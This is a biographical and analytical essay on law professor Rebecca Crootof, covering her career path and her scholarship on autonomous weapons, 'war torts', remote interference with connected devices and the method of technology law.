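# Rebecca Crootof: from Yale's Information Society Project to Richmond law professor

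## Education, the Information Society Project and the move to Richmond

Rebecca Crootof is an American legal scholar who studies how law and new technology change each other, especially in war. She is the Nancy Litchfield Hicks Professor of Law at the University of Richmond School of Law in Virginia. Richmond Law lists her specialties as technology law, public international law, international humanitarian law (the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict) and torts (civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation).

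Reporters often ask Crootof about autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Richmond Law's *Dean's Report* (2025) reprints a comment she gave for a news article. She said that everyone can support human oversight of such weapons while disagreeing about what it means in practice, so the idea gives their designers little help. She tends to start from a principle that nobody opposes, as she does here, and ask what it would require someone to do. She has also proposed that states pay for accidental harm to civilians in war, and has argued that technology law should be its own subject. In 2024 she became the first visiting scholar for ethical, legal and societal implications at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

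### Teaching and civil rights work

Crootof did not set out to be a lawyer. In a 2019 interview with Richmond Law, she recalled that her grandmother liked to predict she would become one, and that she would answer "Never." She earned a B.A. cum laude in English, with a minor in mathematics, from Pomona College in California, then taught ninth-grade English for a year. According to Richmond Law Magazine's *The technology battlefield*, the school was confronting a history of racial discrimination. Crootof became involved in its response, and when the year ended she looked for civil rights work.

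She found it at an organization in Washington, D.C., that dealt with fair housing, fair employment and access to public places. She gradually moved toward disability cases, and one group of them seems to have changed her mind about law.

A law on accessible buildings had existed for some years, but under the usual interpretation, claims expired two years after a building was constructed. Hardly anyone brings an accessibility claim that early. A tenant who uses a wheelchair may first look at an apartment when the building is ten years old. Developers therefore had little reason to worry about the law, even though their buildings were meant to last for decades.

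Crootof and her colleagues argued instead that if a developer had completed even one building with a given fault in the past two years, a claim could cover every other building by that developer with the same fault. Developers tend to repeat a design, including its mistakes, across the country, so one recent building could expose many older ones to claims. In an interview more than ten years later, Crootof said that the reach of the claims had grown from about 50 apartments to hundreds of thousands. Developers had to retrofit old units and began to design new complexes to be more accessible, although the wording of the law had not changed. Her later writing on liability relies on the same effect, that a credible claim for past harm changes what people build next.

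She also ran into what she calls a "JD ceiling", after the American law degree. She would build a case and hand it to the lawyers, who then no longer needed her. So she applied to law school.

### Yale

Crootof entered Yale Law School in 2008, intending to become a civil rights litigator. She nearly dropped out in her first semester because she could not see how the old cases related to the work she wanted to do. The frequent American drone strikes in Pakistan at the time drew her toward human rights law, the law of war and new technology. She connects this interest with the science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s that she found in her father's attic as a child, in which "humans in new situations" still behaved like humans.

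She received her J.D. in 2011, the same year the *Yale Law Journal* published her article on treaties that American courts will not enforce directly but that can still influence how judges read a statute. According to Richmond Law's *Rebecca Crootof*, she then clerked for Judge Mark R. Kravitz of the federal district court in Connecticut in 2011–12 and for Judge John M. Walker Jr. of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2012–13.

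Yale was then starting the first PhD in law at an American school. Most American law professors hold a J.D., and some add a doctorate in another field such as economics or history. Yale's program was for people who already had a J.D. and wanted to teach, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Law school* (2012), and its first students were to start in the fall of 2013. The degree required coursework, qualifying examinations after the first year, and a dissertation in the form of either a book or three law review articles, according to Above the Law's *Calling Dr. Law*.

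Crootof was one of five students chosen from 82 applicants for the first class of Yale's Ph.D. in law. She graduated in 2016 with Maureen Brady and Rory Van Loo, the other two members of the class to finish that spring. *First law Ph.D.s set to graduate* (Kan, 2016) reports that legal scholars had doubted the degree from the start. They questioned what it added to a J.D. combined with a Ph.D. in another discipline, or to the teaching fellowships that law schools already offered, and some feared that it would become one more entry requirement for professors. Gordon Silverstein, the dean in charge of graduate programs, told Kan that the writing students accumulate over the three years matters more on the job market than the title. Consistent with this, Crootof's publication list includes six journal articles from 2015 and 2016.

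Her dissertation, *Keeping Pace: New Technology and the Evolution of International Law*, argues that new technology changes the international legal order in two ways. The familiar one is that it creates a need for new rules. It also changes how the sources of international law develop and affect one another. Those sources include treaties, which states negotiate and sign, and custom, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. One of her 2016 articles, "Change Without Consent", is about custom modifying a treaty that the parties never formally amended. The second part of her thesis is important for weapons and cyber operations, where states rarely agree on a new treaty and any change in the law usually has to come by other routes.

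### The Information Society Project

While writing her dissertation, Crootof was also a resident fellow of Yale's Information Society Project, according to her author's note in Crootof (2015), an article on autonomous weapons. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, founded the project in 1997 and directs it. Stanford Law School's *Jack Balkin* describes it as an interdisciplinary center for the study of law and new information technologies. Its members hold conferences and weekly talks, write policy papers and file briefs in court cases. Resident fellowships help fellows move into teaching or public service. In its call for 2008–09 fellows, the Yale Information Society Project invited applications from recent graduates of law schools and PhD programs who worked on anything from telecommunications and privacy to biotechnology, and offered a salary of about $42,000.

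In 2016 Crootof became the project's executive director, while Balkin remained director. Kan had reported that two of the three new PhDs were going to tenure-track jobs and the third to run a research center. Crootof was executive director until 2019 and also held an appointment as research scholar and lecturer in law. *Rebecca Crootof*, a Just Security profile from that period, mentions a course she taught on domestic and international ways of regulating disruptive technologies. In the spring of 2017 the project hosted We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's notice, admission was free and there was a workshop beforehand at Brown University's robotics initiative.

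For those three years Crootof, an international lawyer, ran a center where most people worked on the internet, speech, privacy and intellectual property. Her dissertation was already heading toward treating technology law as a single field, an interest that this mix of subjects may have strengthened. She remains an affiliate fellow and still presents work in progress at the project's lunches, most recently in April 2026.

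### Richmond and the outside roles

Crootof joined Richmond as an assistant professor in the fall of 2019, as Richmond Law announced in *Celebrating Faculty Hires & Promotions* (2019). She became an associate professor in 2022 and a full professor in 2024, when the school also gave her tenure, according to Richmond Law's *Celebrating 2024 Faculty Promotions* (2024). She received the Hicks professorship after that promotion and before December 16, 2025, when Richmond Law's *Endowed Faculty* (2025) listed her as its holder. Hal Hicks endowed it in honor of his wife, a 1985 graduate, and it is the first professorship at the school to bear a woman's name. Jessica Erickson, a corporate law scholar, had held it from 2022.

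At Richmond she teaches Torts, Technology Law, and a course on national security and new technologies. In her view, Torts fits with the other two because tort law is one of the first places where a new technology forces the law to change. She points out that many of the classic cases were about who is responsible for the harm done by railroads, cars or cameras.

Alongside the teaching she has taken on a number of editorial and advisory roles:

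- Since 2017 she has been associate editor for AI and law at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, a computer science journal. Associate editors typically find referees for a paper and recommend whether to publish it.
- She joined the editorial board of the *Journal of National Security Law and Policy* in 2019. Members of such boards advise the editors on what the journal should cover and accept.
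- Since 2021 she has been a contributing editor for technology law at Jotwell, whose full name is the *Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*. It is an online journal of short reviews of the best new legal scholarship, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin Presents Papers at the Yale Workshop* (2019), and Froomkin founded it. Crootof published a review there in each year from 2022 to 2024, all on responsibility and its limits.
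- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had her on its Task Force on AI and National Security from 2018, and CNAS's *Dr. Rebecca Crootof* now lists her in its AI Governance Forum. The work includes expert workshops. One in 2020 dealt with draft principles for weapons with autonomous functions, another in 2021 with how to test and evaluate systems.
- In 2019 she joined a council of advisers that Liechtenstein's mission to the United Nations set up on cyberwarfare and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The council's subject is when a cyber operation could amount to a crime that the court can try.

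From 2018 to 2024 Crootof was also a legal and ethical consultant to the Joint Advanced Warfighting Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit in Alexandria, Virginia, that does research for the US Defense Department. This job bears on her independence as a commentator on the military. She held it while she wrote most of her work on who should pay for civilian harm, and in its last year it overlapped with her DARPA post.

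Her publications do not seem written to protect a client. She has argued for liability for accidents in war, which would cost the Pentagon money. In April 2026, after her consulting and DARPA post had both ended, she wrote in Lawfare, a national security law site, that the Pentagon, and not AI, was to blame for preventable targeting mistakes. She has also attended private workshops of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which seeks to restrain armies. Any influence from the defense work would more likely show in which questions she takes up than in how she answers them, and that is hard to judge from outside.

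### "Consent Is Not Enough"

Crootof's early articles were on international law, and she wrote several of them with Oona Hathaway, a professor at Yale. "Consent Is Not Enough", which they published with other co-authors in 2016, is a good example of how she argues.

The United Nations Charter forbids a state to use force on another state's territory unless the host government validly consents. Suppose a government invites a foreign air force to help against a criminal gang, and the air force kills the gang's leader with a missile. Because of the invitation, the strike does not violate the host's sovereignty, but whether the killing was lawful depends on whether an armed conflict was going on.

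Fighting inside one country counts as an armed conflict if it meets two conditions. The state must be fighting an armed group organized enough to have a command structure, and the violence must be intense, which means significant and protracted military operations and more than sporadic crime. If both conditions hold, the law of war applies and soldiers may kill enemy fighters, within limits. If either fails, peacetime law applies, including human rights law, and the state may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A government cannot authorize a foreign force to do what it could not lawfully do itself, such as bomb a suspect in peacetime. Both states must determine independently whether there is an armed conflict.

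Crootof applied this to American operations in Latin America in *A Dangerous Legal Loophole*, a 2026 Just Security article. In March 2026 the United States announced joint operations with Ecuador against organized crime. Soon afterwards it said it had taken part in a strike on a drug camp, which turned out to be a dairy farm. Guatemala agreed to a similar partnership in May, though it denied having permitted strikes. In June a joint operation with Venezuela killed Héctor Rusthenford Guerrero Flores, the leader of the gang Tren de Aragua. Crootof concluded that such strikes are "probably unlawful" if host consent is their only basis.

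The United States has also claimed to be in an armed conflict with some of these groups. Crootof found little factual support for the claim and no sign that officials had applied the two-part test, but she granted that the public does not have all the facts and that some of the conflicts may meet the test. She gave Ecuador, where gang violence has killed thousands, as an example of a place where one might. Such a finding would not apply to the rest of the region.

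There is also a legal objection. States disagree about how far their human rights obligations apply to their forces abroad, and if those obligations do not apply, American forces might be free to do in Ecuador what they could not do at home. Crootof answers that a state acting with a host government's consent must comply with that government's human rights obligations to its own citizens. She also cites Ashley Deeks, another international law scholar, who has proposed a "duty to inquire" whether the host government had the legal authority to agree.

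That seems a good answer where the intervening state has only consent to rely on. It helps less against a government that insists it is at war, because the argument then depends on facts about gangs and casualties that governments mostly keep to themselves. The test is also weak in practice because the two states that have to apply it both want the strike.

### Crimes, torts and the responsibility of states

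Most of Crootof's later work concerns what happens after such a mistake, and it relies on a few legal distinctions. For example, an air force might aim a missile at an arms depot during a war and kill a family in the house next door. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. An attack can satisfy all of these rules and still kill the family, so the deaths alone do not make it unlawful.

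A crime is a wrong that the state punishes, and to convict someone of a serious one, a prosecutor generally has to prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent. A tort leads to compensation, and the wrongdoer's state of mind often matters much less. Under a negligence rule, relatives of the dead would have to show that the air force failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the missile caused the deaths, however careful everybody had been. State responsibility is the body of rules under which a state must make reparation for breaking international law. A lawful attack therefore creates no duty to pay, and even after an unlawful one, the relatives usually depend on their own government to press the claim.

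In the example, it is quite possible that nobody committed a crime, the state broke no rule, and the relatives have no claim against anyone. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, meaning serious harm for which the law holds no person or state responsible. Crootof told Richmond Law Magazine that most accidents in war have systemic causes and involve no criminal intent, and that "Accidents happen" is "not an adequate answer" for anyone who wants fewer civilian deaths.

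## Autonomous weapons and the limits of criminal law, 2015 to 2018

Crootof's main articles on autonomous weapon systems date from her years at Yale, when a campaign to ban these weapons had just reached the United Nations. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a ban in December 2012. In May 2014 delegates from more than eighty states met to discuss a ban, and several asked for a clearer idea of what it would cover.

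In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) tried to define autonomous weapons in a way that a treaty could use. Existing definitions gave odd results. The British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of understanding, so its policy against using autonomous weapons did not exclude any weapon that could be built at the time. The philosopher Peter Asaro counted any automated system that can kill without a specific human decision, which includes even the crudest landmine. Crootof thought the legal definition should depend only on whether a person has to act before the weapon uses force against a particular target.

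### The definition and three tests

Her definition has four parts. The first is "a weapon system", which need not be lethal or even physical. She counts Stuxnet, the computer worm thought to have wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Second, the system must act on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints", meaning it processes what its sensors pick up, within limits set by its program, rather than simply reacting to a trigger. Third, it must be "capable of" attacking by itself, so it remains autonomous even if its operators always keep it in a supervised mode. Finally, "independently selecting and engaging targets" means it must be able both to choose a target and to attack it by itself.

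Crootof explains the last part with a robot vacuum cleaner. In one mode, the owner puts the machine on a dirty spot and it cleans there. In another, the owner switches it on and it works out where to go. The machine picks its "targets" only in the second mode, but having that mode makes it an autonomous machine however the owner uses it.

A remotely piloted drone is only semi-autonomous, because a person has to choose the target before it can fire, even though it may fly itself, follow a vehicle and suggest a target. Crootof calls an ordinary landmine automated, because it explodes when something presses on it and draws no conclusions. A mine that calculated whether it was under a child or a tank before exploding would meet her test for an autonomous weapon.

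The Harpy, an Israeli weapon already in service in 2015, also qualifies as an autonomous weapon. It flies over an area looking for enemy radars and destroys those that match its program. The person who launches it does not know which radars it will hit. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

Missile defenses are harder to classify. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a shot, and an operator has seconds to approve it. That approval nominally makes the system semi-autonomous, but Crootof doubted that it means much, since people tend to trust the computer and lose concentration when they watch several systems at once. She would treat a system as effectively autonomous unless the operator has time to consider the target's identity, its military value and the risk to others. She also admitted that the line between automated and autonomous is somewhat arbitrary, because a mine that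 weighs whatever steps on it is only slightly more sophisticated than an ordinary one.

### Lawful in some places, and hard to ban

If the Harpy counts, autonomous weapons were already in use, and Crootof built both of her main conclusions on that.

The first is that such weapons are not inherently unlawful. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at lawful targets or control its effects, if it causes needless suffering, or if a treaty forbids it. Campaigners said that autonomous weapons were bound to fail this test because machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. Crootof agreed that machines could not do so in 2015. But such a weapon can still be lawful where there are no civilians, or against targets that do not look like civilians. The Harpy detects only radars. South Korea's armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, watches parts of the demilitarized zone where the army can presume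 that anyone present is a fighter.

Machines also could not judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, but a commander can judge that in advance if the weapon will strike soon after launch and in a known area. With the technology of the time, therefore, nobody could lawfully send an autonomous weapon on a long mission or into unfamiliar surroundings, as Crootof said. In the article, Crootof often disagreed with the campaigners, but this was still a large restriction.

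Crootof argued in part that states used these weapons and hardly anyone objected. This is good evidence that some uses are lawful, but weak evidence about machines that target people, because most of her examples shoot at missiles, aircraft or radars. She granted that critics had a stronger objection to such machines than their usual one. Even on a battlefield without civilians, a machine would have to tell a fighter from a wounded fighter, whom the law protects. She answered that this objection applies only to weapons aimed at people, so it does not show that the whole class is unlawful.

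She also predicted that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would probably fail. She examined nine kinds of weapon or warfare that states had tried to ban, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identified eight factors that seem to help a ban succeed.

| What helps a ban | Crootof's assessment in 2015 |
|---|---|
| The weapon causes needless suffering | No: a robot's bullet wounds like a soldier's |
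| It is inherently indiscriminate | No: some systems can be used with care |
| It is ineffective | No: it can react faster than a person |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Often not |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Unlikely: uses are still emerging and breaches are hard to detect |
| Earlier rules cover similar weapons | None directly relevant |
| The public and campaigners are engaged | Yes, through a strong campaign |
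| Enough states are committed | No: only a few had asked for a ban |

A weapon's usefulness seems to matter most in whether states will accept a ban on it. States were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons but much less willing to ban bombing once they had airplanes. They gave up lasers that blind permanently, but they could still dazzle an enemy with other lasers. Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would also be especially hard to detect, because an outsider cannot see whether a person approved a shot. Defining the banned weapons is difficult too, because states will refuse a broad definition that covers their missile defenses, and one narrow enough to satisfy them may cover nothing they want to build.

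Crootof recommended regulating autonomous weapons through a general treaty, to which states could add detailed protocols. One of her suggestions was to treat human consent like fuel, so that a weapon would have to check in with its operator at intervals and would shut down or destroy itself if nobody renewed the permission.

### An airliner shot down and nobody to convict

The 2015 article left open who is responsible when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. Crootof took up that question in *War Torts* (2016), starting with the law of war crimes.

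A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law that a person commits willfully. Courts have usually taken "willfully" to mean intentionally or recklessly, where recklessness is seeing that something terrible may happen and going ahead anyway, so carelessness is not enough. The general rule in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and requires "intent and knowledge". These rules rest on the assumption that someone with a guilty mind is behind every atrocity.

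On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Crootof asks whether anyone could be held accountable if an autonomous weapon system had fired the missile.

Criminal responsibility is easy to assign in some versions of this case. A programmer who had set the system to attack airliners would be guilty of a war crime, as would an officer who switched it on beneath a busy air route knowing that it could not tell an airliner from a bomber. The difficult version is one in which everyone behaved reasonably. The system had passed its tests, its crew had good reason to trust it, and an unforeseen software interaction caused it to misidentify the airliner as a military aircraft.

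Crootof thinks something like this is bound to happen sooner or later. She relies on "normal accident" theory, the idea that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will eventually fail, even in industries as careful as nuclear power and spaceflight. In war, people also have less information and less time, and an enemy is trying to make the system fail.

In the hard version, the crew, the programmers and the manufacturer neither meant to kill the passengers nor knowingly risked their lives, and the weapon has no state of mind for a court to examine. The commander might still be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds superiors guilty if they knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime, could have prevented or punished it, and did nothing. But the weapon committed no crime, because it cannot act willfully. Nobody can punish it, and it may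 fire before anyone can intervene. Knowing that machines sometimes go wrong is not enough to make the commander guilty either. An international tribunal has required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and if a general awareness of risk met that standard, every commander would be guilty in advance.

Several writers had proposed to close this accountability gap by adapting command responsibility to machines. Crootof objected that all such proposals would in effect make negligence a war crime. Careless, fatal accidents are common in war, at checkpoints for example, so "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would then bring either no cases or only the politically convenient ones, and convictions for real atrocities would lose some of their force. She also thought it unjust to brand people as criminals for something they neither chose nor foresaw.

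The point about injustice seems right for the hard case. The fear that everybody would become a criminal is less convincing, because states could write a narrower offense, such as fielding a weapon without testing it properly. Crootof herself says courts already judge commanders by something close to gross negligence, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. She answers that a rule for one kind of weapon would spread to others, since it is hard to explain why careless users of autonomous systems should go to prison but careless drone operators should not.

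### Making the state pay

She suggested borrowing from tort law instead. By her account, industrial machines in the nineteenth century accidentally injured large numbers of strangers, and tort law changed in response. She proposed the name "war torts" for serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. The same act could be both a war crime and a war tort, just as an assault can lead to both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

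The standard for autonomous weapons would be strict liability. The state that fielded the system would pay for the harm done by its violation unless it could prove that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. In the MH17 example, the families would need to show whose weapon it was and what it did, without having to find the faulty line of code or the person who wrote it.

Crootof gives several reasons for choosing this over negligence:

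- Proof of carelessness would be nearly impossible to obtain when the decision came out of millions of lines of code written by a team.
- Tort law already applies strict liability to activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully, such as keeping a dangerous animal. A weapon built to kill, which will sometimes kill the wrong people, belongs in that group.
- Under negligence a state that took reasonable care would owe nothing, however often it used the weapon. Under strict liability each additional use adds to the expected bill, so the state has a reason to use it less.
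- The state designs or buys the weapon, decides where it goes and can protect it from hackers. It can also afford to pay.

The closest real case is Iran Air flight 655. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot the airliner down over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people, 66 of them children. According to Crootof, the ship's new Aegis combat system mislabeled the plane as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorized the shot despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. She uses the case to show how states behave afterwards, though it is not her hard case because people made the decision. The United States soon offered the families money, and in 1996 it settled Iran's lawsuit for $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. She concludes that states may object less to paying than to being called criminals, and that a separate word for the wrong might make them more willing to accept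 responsibility.

That is plausible, but the settlement comes to about $213,000 for each person killed, which does not look like enough to change how a navy operates. Whether strict liability deters anyone would depend on the size of the awards.

States would also need a reason to agree to any of this. Environmental lawyers have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border damage, and few have come into force. Crootof argues that weapons are different because a disaster would create such demand for punishment that courts would stretch criminal law to meet it, and states would rather pay than let that happen. Flight 655 does not support her argument, since nobody was publicly punished and criminal law stayed as it was.

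The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and when Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general. She suggested a special tribunal with independent officials who would bring claims for victims, who seldom have the money to sue a state and whose governments often have political reasons not to.

In the 2016 article, a war tort is still a violation of the law, so relatives of the family living next to the arms depot would get nothing under the proposal if the attack was lawful. Crootof left that case for later work.

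### Human Rights Watch's answer

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with the same Harvard clinic, had already examined criminal law and found the same gap for nearly the same reasons. It also found that victims would do little better by suing in the United States, because the military is immune from claims over its combat activities and its choice of weapons, and contractors are largely immune if they built what the government ordered. It recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

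The two sides partly disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist. Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" and called Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun precursors, while Crootof classed the same systems as autonomous weapons. Nobody disputes what these systems can do, only how to classify them. The difference matters because her argument that states will not give up weapons they already rely on is weaker against a campaign that was not asking them to give up those weapons.

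Crootof and Human Rights Watch also disagree about the purpose of accountability. Human Rights Watch considered compensation without proof of fault and rejected it, arguing that victims are entitled to see those responsible punished and future harm deterred. Crootof thinks punishment makes sense only if somebody is guilty, and in the hard case nobody is. She seems to have the better argument on deterrence, since a state that must pay for every accident has at least some reason to prevent them. But Human Rights Watch is right that money does not provide retribution. Its solution is to ban the weapons, which works only if the states that build them join the ban.

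But it contained a good argument against her preference for regulation. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in a desert. Even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. Armies could likewise take a weapon that is lawful only in places like the demilitarized zone and use it elsewhere.

### Human control and the limits of analogy

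Human Rights Watch defined the weapons it opposed as those that choose and attack targets without "meaningful human control", a phrase many governments liked. Crootof pointed out that requiring such control would not close the accountability gap, although some governments hoped it would because a person would always be in charge. A well-trained, well-informed operator can use a well-tested weapon that still does something terrible and unexpected. A court would know whom to look at, but that person would not have acted willfully.

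The phrase "meaningful human control" was popular partly because it was vague, and states that endorsed it could mean quite different things. In "A Meaningful Floor for 'Meaningful Human Control'", also from 2016, Crootof proposed that, at a minimum, no interpretation should be allowed to weaken the duties that international humanitarian law already places on attackers. A rule that a person must approve every shot could fail to meet that minimum if a hurried operator made more mistakes than the machine would alone.

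"Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy" (2018) examines lawyers' habit of comparing a new thing to an old one when no rule covers it. Crootof considered and rejected four comparisons for autonomous weapon systems: weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals. Treating the system as a weapon understates its independence, because the law of weapons assumes that whoever fires one has chosen the target. The other three comparisons overstate its independence. A combatant has legal duties and can stand trial for breaking them, which makes no sense for a machine. The law on child soldiers exists largely to protect children from the adults who recruit them, and a machine needs no such protection. Animals may seem the closest match because they act unpredictably and cannot be guilty, but the law of war barely covers them, and a dog does not run on software that can be copied or hacked.

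All four comparisons also encourage people to picture a single robot with a body, when an autonomous system may be code spread across a network. Crootof concluded that extending old rules would not be enough and that states needed to write new ones. The war torts proposal is consistent with this conclusion because it uses strict liability for dangerous animals as a precedent without classifying the weapons as animals.

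### The forecast about a ban, to December 2026

No ban has followed, and the weapons have moved closer to what the campaigners feared. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking Russian targets without human help. Their maker, Saker, provided the information and described this use as small in scale. Outsiders have little means of checking such a claim, because a strike looks the same whether or not somebody approved it. Crootof described this detection problem in 2015, and it would make any ban difficult to enforce.

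The diplomatic talks, held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have been slow. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling states can hold up the rest. Its Review Conference was due to meet in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, more than twelve years after the first meeting of the talks. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, published four days before the conference was due to open, described its task as deliberating on what could form the basis of a future instrument. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December 3 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, still called for a ban, this time specifically on autonomous weapons that target people.

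Such a ban would be easier to reach than the one Crootof expected to fail. States could keep the Harpy and their missile defenses, much as they kept other lasers when they gave up blinding ones. The ban would cover the weapons against which she conceded the legal objection was strongest, and one of the rules she suggested in 2015 would have restricted autonomous weapons to nonhuman targets. The main obstacle would be the war in Ukraine, if armies there come to depend on drones that can pick out soldiers after the enemy jams the link to the operator.

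## Making technology law a subject, 2018 to 2026

Machines other than weapons can also leave an injured person with nobody to sue. In July 2018 Crootof published two blog posts, *Introducing the Internet of Torts* and *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, about cars and other goods that stay connected to a company after the sale. She expanded them into an article, *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019), on "remote interference", her term for a company changing or switching off a physical device from a distance, with a software update or by ending a service the device needs.

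### A garage door and a burglar

Technology has changed how lenders enforce car loans. Repossessing a car used to be expensive, so lenders usually waited until a borrower had missed two or more payments, and they often tried to negotiate first. Their agents had to avoid a "breach of the peace", and in some states a spoken objection from the owner was enough to stop them. A lender can now install a device that disables the car remotely, and use it a few days after a missed payment. Borrowers have told reporters about cars that shut off while idling in an intersection, and about parents who could not take a child to the emergency room. One man said his car kept shutting down even when he had paid, and he had to rig the starter with a screwdriver to get home.

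A company may also act out of spite. In April 2017, a customer having trouble with the Garadget, an internet-connected garage door opener, left an angry comment and a one-star review. Denis Grisak, the device's inventor, responded by cutting the customer's unit off from the company's server. The customer had not yet activated the opener, so nothing worse happened. But suppose another customer's opener goes dead with the door up, and a burglar walks in and injures the owner. The owner could try several claims against the company, but each has a weak point on Crootof's reading of the law.

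| Claim | Why it may fail now | What Crootof would change |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of warranty | The implied promise of quality covers goods as they were at the time of sale, and a court may decide that the customer mainly bought a service | Add an implied warranty that the company will interfere only reasonably |
| Interference with property | The terms of service mentioned remote shut-offs, so the owner consented | Nothing, since it would mean rewriting the rule on consent |
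| Defective product | Remote control is a deliberate feature, the terms warned of it, and courts judge a design as it was when sold | Recognize an "interference defect" when a company makes a device dangerous after the sale |
| Negligence | It is unclear how much care the company owes | Recognize a duty to users and bystanders to interfere only when it is reasonably safe |

The terms of service may also waive or cap much of the company's liability, though not for defective products. Amazon's terms for its Alexa voice service include a $50 cap. Courts generally refuse to enforce a waiver for deliberate harm, so a company that shut off the opener in revenge for a bad review would probably lose its protection. If software shuts the opener off automatically after a missed payment, the waiver may hold, even though the risk of burglary is the same. Crootof proposes that courts presume a company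 cannot waive liability for foreseeable physical harm.

Negligence is probably the owner's best claim, but the court would first have to decide what duty the company owed. It would probably reason by analogy, and its choice of analogy would largely determine the outcome, as with autonomous weapons. A repossession agent owes a borrower almost nothing beyond keeping the peace. An electricity company must give notice before it cuts a customer off, and that notice must reflect the likely damage. A landlord must take reasonable steps against foreseeable crime, which would help the owner, but landlords owe much less to a tenant who has stopped paying.

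The opener company could argue that it isn't liable for a burglary because the burglar acted independently. In *Stahlecker v. Ford*, a 2003 Nebraska case, a woman's car failed in a remote area, where a man found and murdered her. The court dismissed her parents' suit against the carmaker because the murderer had acted independently. But a Massachusetts court held an inn liable to residents hurt in a fire set by an arsonist, because the inn had no escape route. Crootof wants courts to treat the opener company like the inn, because an open door makes burglary more likely and the company was best placed to prevent it.

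The law may not move this way. When railroads and factories began to injure strangers in large numbers, American courts made it harder to sue, replacing something close to strict liability with negligence. They made it easier again in the twentieth century, after mass production had distanced manufacturers from their customers. Crootof cited the industrial accidents in 2016 to support war torts, but in her fuller 2019 account, the law's first response to them favored industry. She thinks the law could make it either harder or easier to sue over connected devices, and that people's expectations will follow the law, so few juries will find remote shut-offs unreasonable once everybody is used to them.

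She admits that more liability has drawbacks. Lenders who can disable a car will lend to riskier borrowers, and companies with more to lose will watch their customers more closely. The article's larger weakness is its evidence, since most of her examples come from news reports and it does not estimate how often remote interference injures anyone. This makes it hard to tell whether the problem needs a new kind of legal claim or just a few sensible rulings.

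### A method for any technology

Crootof told Richmond Law Magazine that Ford had applied for a patent on a car that could repossess itself. After a missed payment, the car would drive from the borrower's driveway to a public road, where it would be easier to tow, or to a junkyard if it was not worth keeping. She asked what would happen if a child were in the back seat or a cat were asleep behind a rear wheel.

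Her article on the subject, "Remote Repossession" (2024), deliberately follows a method she developed with BJ Ard, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard argued that lawyers waste effort by treating each technology separately, because the same few questions recur. "Techlaw" is their word for technology law, the study of how law and technology shape each other, across all technologies. Their later coursebook, *Technology Law*, presents the method in three steps.

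The first step is to find out what is uncertain, and the self-repossessing car raises all three of the uncertainties they describe:

- **Application:** Does existing law cover this, and how? There may be a gap, where no rule seems to fit, or an overlap, where several do. Repossession law forbids a breach of the peace, but it is not obvious what that means when nobody comes to take the car. Crootof looked to the purpose of the rule, which is public safety, and asked how best to preserve it.
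- **Normative:** What should the law do? Old-fashioned repossession gave borrowers some protection that nobody had needed to write down, such as a chance to dispute the claim and a human being to deal with. A car that drives itself away removes both, even if it hits nobody.
- **Institutional:** Who should decide? A judge in a suit over a crash has to rule on that crash, and is poorly placed to consider a borrower who lost a car without any explanation.

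Lawmakers then choose between a permissive approach, which means waiting to see what goes wrong, and a precautionary one, which means regulating early. Crootof and Ard point out that this choice also determines who has to campaign for a change in the law. If lawmakers wait, the people harmed by the technology have to do it. Crootof chose precaution in this case, where those people are borrowers behind on their payments, who are scattered and short of money, while lenders are organized.

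Crootof and Ard's last step is to choose whether to extend existing law, create new law, or reassess a whole legal regime. Extending the law, often by analogy, is quick and usually works. For example, this year's speed limits apply to next year's Honda Civic without a hearing. For the self-repossessing car, Crootof concluded that extending the old rule would protect safety but not the borrower's other interests, so the law should spell those out in advance.

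New law can regulate a particular device or an activity, whatever device is used. A statute about remote ignition locks would not cover Ford's car, but one about repossessing a car with no person present would cover both. The broader rule should last longer, but it will also apply to machines its drafters never considered.

The method does not settle disputes about values. Someone who cares most about cheap credit could follow every step and still choose to wait. The authors accept this, and also that someone could reach Crootof's conclusions without knowing the method. They present it more as a good checklist, which keeps a lawyer from stopping after the safety question.

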